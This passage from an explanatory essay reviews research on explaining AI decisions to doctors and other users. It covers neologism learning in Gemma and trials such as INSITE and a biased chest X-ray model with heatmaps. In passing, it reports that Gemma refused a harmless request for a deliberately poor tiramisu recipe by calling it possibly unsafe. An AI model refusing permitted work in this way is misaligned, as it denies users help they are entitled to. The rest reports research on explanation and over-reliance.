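In one experiment, the researchers tried to capture what Gemma, a language model from Google, rates as a good answer. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each request, then trained the new word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers meant to be extremely good in this sense, and 3.2 to those meant to be extremely "not good". When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", Gemma replied that the recipe might be unsafe and refused. This fits its scores, since it often rated refusals lowest.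 The gap of 0.6 points is small, though, and a person still had to read the answers to work out what the word meant.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) had models define the new words themselves. One model, defining a word trained on incorrect answers, mentioned a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. The researchers checked a definition by putting it into a prompt and measuring whether it produced the same behaviour as the word. REX's stories need this kind of test, because it compares an explanation with what the system does.

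Some definitions passed for reasons that would not help a user. The researchers found "machine-only synonyms", their term for words that people see as unrelated but that affect the model similarly. A doctor given one as a definition could use it in a prompt but would not understand it.

Hewitt and colleagues concede in their 2025 proposal that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They judge a word by whether people can use it to get what they want from the model, such as an answer that is good in Gemma's sense but short. For someone who writes prompts all day, that may be enough to make a word worth learning. But a doctor would need to know that "tuberculosis-M" had influenced this patient's diagnosis, and the word alone can't establish that. She might also have to learn the word again after an update, since the numbers that represent it come from training with one particular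 model.

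## Do these explanations help the people who receive them?

The physicians who ranked explanation first in the Stanford survey had not seen an example, so they were rating only the idea. Later researchers gave explanations to doctors, students, engineers and people pricing used cars. An explanation can help someone in at least four ways, and each has to be measured separately.

| Possible benefit to a doctor | How a researcher can measure it |
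|---|---|
| She likes the explanation | Ask her how clear or helpful it is |
| She understands the program | Ask her to predict its answer for a new patient, or what would change its answer for this one |
| She makes better decisions | Compare her accuracy with that of doctors who saw the same advice without the explanation |
| She knows when to distrust the program | Measure her accuracy separately for cases where the program is right and cases where it is wrong |

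A doctor can gain some of these benefits without the others. She might enjoy reading why a program rated a pneumonia patient with asthma as low risk, correctly predict that it will rate the next such patient the same way, and mistakenly send both home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

Explanations can improve a doctor's decisions without helping her spot the program's mistakes. Suppose the program is right in 75% of cases, the doctor alone is right in 60%, and she chooses at random when to follow it. If she follows it in half of her cases, she is right 67.5% of the time. If explanations persuade her to follow it in 80% of cases, she is right 72% of the time, but only because she defers more often to a program that is more accurate than she is.

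### The INSITE trial

Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE on six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students. INSITE is the program that picks out the findings and chains of variables behind a belief network's answer. The test used the ALARM network, whose 37 variables describe a patient's heart and lungs during surgery. ALARM takes monitor readings and gives the probabilities of several emergencies.

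Each of the ten cases consisted of a short description of the patient and the operation, along with nine monitor readings. For each case, the participants wrote the possible diagnoses, their reasons and what they would do next. They then consulted ALARM and answered the same questions again. In half the cases, they could also use INSITE to explain ALARM's conclusions. The researchers matched the participants by experience and the cases by difficulty, then decided at random who would get explanations for which cases.

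This gave 130 case readings, 65 with explanations and 65 without. An anaesthesiologist who had not worked on either program judged whether the diagnoses were correct.

| Number of case readings in which... | Without explanations | With explanations | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the participant added a wrong diagnosis after using the computer | 7 | 1 | p = 0.03 |
| the wrong share of the listed diagnoses grew | 6 | 0 | p = 0.01 |
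| the wrong share of the listed diagnoses shrank | 13 | 16 | none given |
| the participant became more confident | 19 | 31 | p < 0.05 |
| the participant rated the advice better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 | not significant |
| the participant rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 | p = 0.01 |
| the participant judged the network too simple for the case | 14 | 24 | p = 0.10 |

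Each p is the probability of getting results at least this uneven if explanations make no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

The explanations mainly stopped people from adding wrong diagnoses after consulting the program, which was right, and did little to remove mistakes they had already made. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that participants who disagreed with ALARM gave more weight to its probabilities once they could see the reasons for them.

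The result for confidence depends on how it is measured. Participants chose their next step from four options, ranging from "keep monitoring" to "treat the problem". By this measure, confidence rose in 24 readings with explanations and 20 without, and fell in four of each. The difference was not significant. The figures of 31 and 19 come from the anaesthesiologist, who informally judged the participants' planned actions, taking into account how difficult and invasive they were.

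The evidence about wrong diagnoses is also weaker than the reported p of 0.03 suggests. That figure matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences that favour explanations. A two-sided test gives about 0.06. Both tests treat the 130 readings as independent, although they came from only 13 people. One careless participant could have produced several of the seven new mistakes. Suermondt and Cooper fairly call the trial a pilot study.

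They also call the difference in the last row of the table significant, though a p of 0.10 would not usually count. If the difference is real, it is the most encouraging result in the trial, because it means the explanations made people more critical of the network. Participants could see how many alternative problems ALARM left out, even while it gave them the right answer. They did not find the advice more helpful, so their opinion of the program and their performance with it did not change together.

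To avoid misleading the participants, the researchers chose ten cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first. Any improvement therefore meant closer agreement with the program, and an explanation that simply made people more trusting could have produced the same drop in wrong diagnoses. Suermondt and Cooper saw this problem and left open whether INSITE would create false confidence in a wrong conclusion or help users reject it. More than thirty years later, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* had the same limitation because it also used only cases in which the advice was correct.

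### Does a clear explanation mean that the user understands?

Sevilla and colleagues used the network for the breathless patient to test factor arguments, their step-by-step explanations of how findings affect a belief network's answer. They recruited 25 of their professional contacts, who had backgrounds in computer science and engineering. Seven had never heard of belief networks, 16 had only a general idea of them and two were experienced users.

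The participants compared three kinds of text, each with pictures of the network:

- A plain statement gave the findings and the change in probability. For example, a patient with an abnormal X-ray who is not short of breath has an 80.7% chance of not having bronchitis, up from 55%.
- An "incremental" explanation, a method that Kyrimi and colleagues published in 2020, divided the important findings into those that supported the change and those that did not.
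- A factor argument followed the effect of the findings through the network one step at a time.

The three scenarios covered reasoning from causes to effects, from effects to causes, and between competing causes. Each participant saw two of them, rated each text on two questions from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), then chose the text that had helped them most. The researchers discarded the answers of four people who had misunderstood the task or hurried through it.

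| | Plain statement | Incremental explanation | Factor argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was easy to follow | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| It helped me understand how and why the probability changed | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes for the most helpful | 9 | 5 | 27 |

Factor arguments scored significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding, but they were not significantly easier to follow than the plain statement. Some participants found the arguments too detailed, while others found the detail useful. Asked which two methods would work best together, participants most often chose the factor argument and the plain statement, with 19 of 36 votes. That combination would give a doctor both the size of the change and the reasons for it.

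The plain statement gave no reasons, yet people gave it an average score of 3.24, leaning slightly towards agreeing that it had helped them understand "how and why" the probability changed. The pictures may have helped, but people may also feel they understand something when they have only read the result, which is a reason for caution about this kind of measurement.

The researchers did not ask anyone to predict the network's answer to a new case. Such a test would be especially useful for factor arguments. Their approximate formula can misstate how strong a finding is, and a participant misled by this could still give the explanation the highest rating.

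BANTER, the program that teaches diagnosis with a belief network, can already test a student's understanding. It can make up a patient and quiz the student on which test would best confirm or rule out a disease. For the 41-year-old woman with abdominal pain, a CT scan is the best way to confirm gallstones, since a positive result raises the probability to 98.7%, compared with 60.1% for ultrasound. Ultrasound is the best way to rule them out, since a negative result lowers the probability to 1.6%, compared with 5.8% for CT. A student who had only memorised "CT is best" would get the question about ruling out gallstones wrong.

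A researcher could test whether explanations help by showing them to half of a class and comparing the two halves' quiz scores on new patients. Haddawy and colleagues report no such trial. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess positions took a similar test on new puzzles.

Researchers rarely test explanations of belief networks on users. Sevilla and colleagues knew of only one earlier study devoted to evaluating such explanations, and noted that those who propose a new method seldom show it to potential users or compare it with an existing one.

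### What happens when the program is wrong?

Three decades later, a large trial addressed the question that INSITE had left open, though with a different kind of model. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The researchers gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

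The clinicians saw two cases without help, and then six with predictions from an AI model. For three of the six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. The Hospitalist adds that a ninth case came with a consultation from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive an explanation with each prediction and 231 to receive only the prediction.

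The explanation was a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most affected the model's answer. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for biased models pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these older patients. Someone who read the heatmaps carefully could have seen that something was wrong.

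Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The next table shows how much the models changed this, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

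The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard model raised it, and the heatmaps did not prevent this. Clinicians who saw the biased model's heatmaps were still about nine percentage points less accurate than they had been without the model.

With the biased model, clinicians who saw the heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could therefore have made clinicians do slightly worse or recovered more than half of the loss, so the result does not rule out an effect.

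The table also shows why one average isn't enough to judge whether explanations help. Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the biased one for some patients and like the standard one for the rest. If the estimates in the table are right, the model's benefit and harm cancel out for clinicians who see only predictions when it is biased for about 20% of patients, since 0.8 × 2.9 is roughly 0.2 × 11.3. With heatmaps, they cancel out at about 33%. In the trial, the researchers set the share at half, and in the INSITE trial it was zero. A hospital can't learn from either figure how often its own model will be wrong.

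The heatmaps had some fidelity, because they highlighted the irrelevant features. But to recognize the bias, a clinician had to notice that the coloured area was bone, remember that low bone density is common in old age, and guess that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A written rule such as "if the patient is 80 or over, pneumonia is likely" would have shown the bias directly, but the trial did not compare heatmaps with rules.

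### Do people follow better advice, or just more advice?

A useful measure of reliance consists of two rates, both calculated from cases where the user and the program initially disagree and one of them is right. The first is how often the user switches to the program's answer when the program is right, and the second is how often the user keeps their own answer when the program is wrong. Someone who always follows the program scores 100% and 0%, and someone who always ignores it scores 0% and 100%. Someone who can tell good advice from bad scores well on both.

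*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that when dermatologists were wrong and the program was right, they switched to the correct answer only 10.0% of the time. When they were right and the program was wrong, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time and abandoned it in the other 14.4%. In these disagreements, then, they were no more willing to change their minds for good advice than for bad. Overall, they followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, but that would happen anyway if they had often reached the right answer by themselves.

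In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in an experiment on used-car prices. An AI system combined evidence from photographs and from the cars' specifications into one piece of advice. The researchers divided the 240 participants into four groups, which saw this advice alone, with the system's separate conclusion from each source, with an explanation in words, or with both. They chose the cases so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two sources agreed.

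People followed the advice more often when they could see that the sources agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing that the sources disagreed did not change their decisions. The verbal explanations made decisions more accurate, but this was because people followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. This is what happened to the imaginary doctor who went from 67.5% to 72%.

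The participants' reaction to agreement was understandable, because outside the experiment two sources that agree are often more reliable than two that conflict, and nobody had told them that these cases were different. Their failure to use disagreement is harder to excuse, because conflicting evidence is a good reason to look at a car again.

Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. In another analysis they cite, which covered 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone.

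*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, includes a medical example that fits this pattern. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its predictions, and then with predictions and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. The last gain was about seven readings out of 875 and was not statistically significant. Because the conditions came in sequence, practice may also have contributed to both gains.

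The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust. The survey did not measure the clinicians' decisions, so these ratings do not conflict with the neurosurgeons' results. Only eight studies in the review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias.

Other reviews report more mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as designers would want. But explanations occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong. In an earlier version of that review, only five studies had measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together. Without all three measures, it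 is hard to tell why accuracy rises.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 57 studies and lists ten that describe over-reliance or related biases, where clinicians sometimes accepted incorrect recommendations. In two other studies, clinicians' reliance stayed the same despite added explanations or better integration into their work.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing whether people follow recommendations. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings than correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

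Confidence can mislead in the same way. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a program suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They tended to feel more confident with the program, but their confidence did not match the program's accuracy. The extra confidence in the INSITE trial was harmless because ALARM was right, but it might have been dangerous if ALARM had been wrong.

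### What helps people catch mistakes?

Some explanations seem to help people reject bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on tutoring decisions, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI system was wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite another in which people relied less on incorrect answers in particular when the explanations were inconsistent. Both results are second-hand, but they make sense if a doctor can compare the causes in an explanation with what she knows, or notice that two parts of it contradict each other.

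Explanations of what would have changed the answer also look promising. In the best-designed study that the medical-imaging review found, 118 people saw either this kind of explanation or one of two kinds that mark the important parts of an image. The first kind scored significantly higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and higher trust is only a benefit when the program is reliable.

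It may also matter whether people can act on an explanation. Mishra and colleagues describe a study of a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts before making its final prediction. Seeing the concepts made people agree with the model more but did not make them more accurate. Their agreement followed the model's actual performance only when they could correct the concepts. Doctors who can only read a concept may take it as further support for the model's prediction, but being able to correct it gives them a reason to check the X-ray.

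Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking, for example by requiring the doctor to record her own diagnosis first. Mishra and colleagues report that such measures reduce over-reliance but take more effort. For their own system, they suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, stating what the conflict means for reliability, and explaining the conflict instead of arguing for each side separately. They did not test these changes.

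### A comparison of all three kinds of system

None of these studies gave people explanations from a rule-based system, a belief network and a neural network on the same task. A study that did so would directly test the claim that systems modelled on experts are easier to explain. Comparing the INSITE trial with the heatmap trial is not a substitute, because the two differed in their participants, diseases and share of wrong answers.

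A fair trial would have to give every doctor the same patients and the same recommendations, so that only the explanations differed. One group could see specialists' rules, another the chain of findings in a belief network, and another how much each input contributed to a neural network's result. A fourth group would see no explanation. The researchers would build the same fault into all three systems, such as treating everyone over 80 as likely to have pneumonia, so that some recommendations were wrong. They would measure how well the doctors predicted each system's answers for new patients and how often they rejected the wrong recommendations.

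If the claim is right, the doctors who saw the specialists' rules should do best on both measures. But their success could come from the wording of the explanation rather than from how the system reasons. A study could separate the two by giving another group the neural network's advice with a reconstructive explanation in a specialist's terms. If these doctors predicted the network's answers and caught its mistakes just as well, the network would not have needed to reason like a specialist.

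Such a trial would have to be large. Jabbour and colleagues had 457 clinicians in two groups, and they could estimate how much heatmaps helped with the biased model only to within about five percentage points. A trial with five groups would need more than 1,100 clinicians to estimate each difference as precisely.
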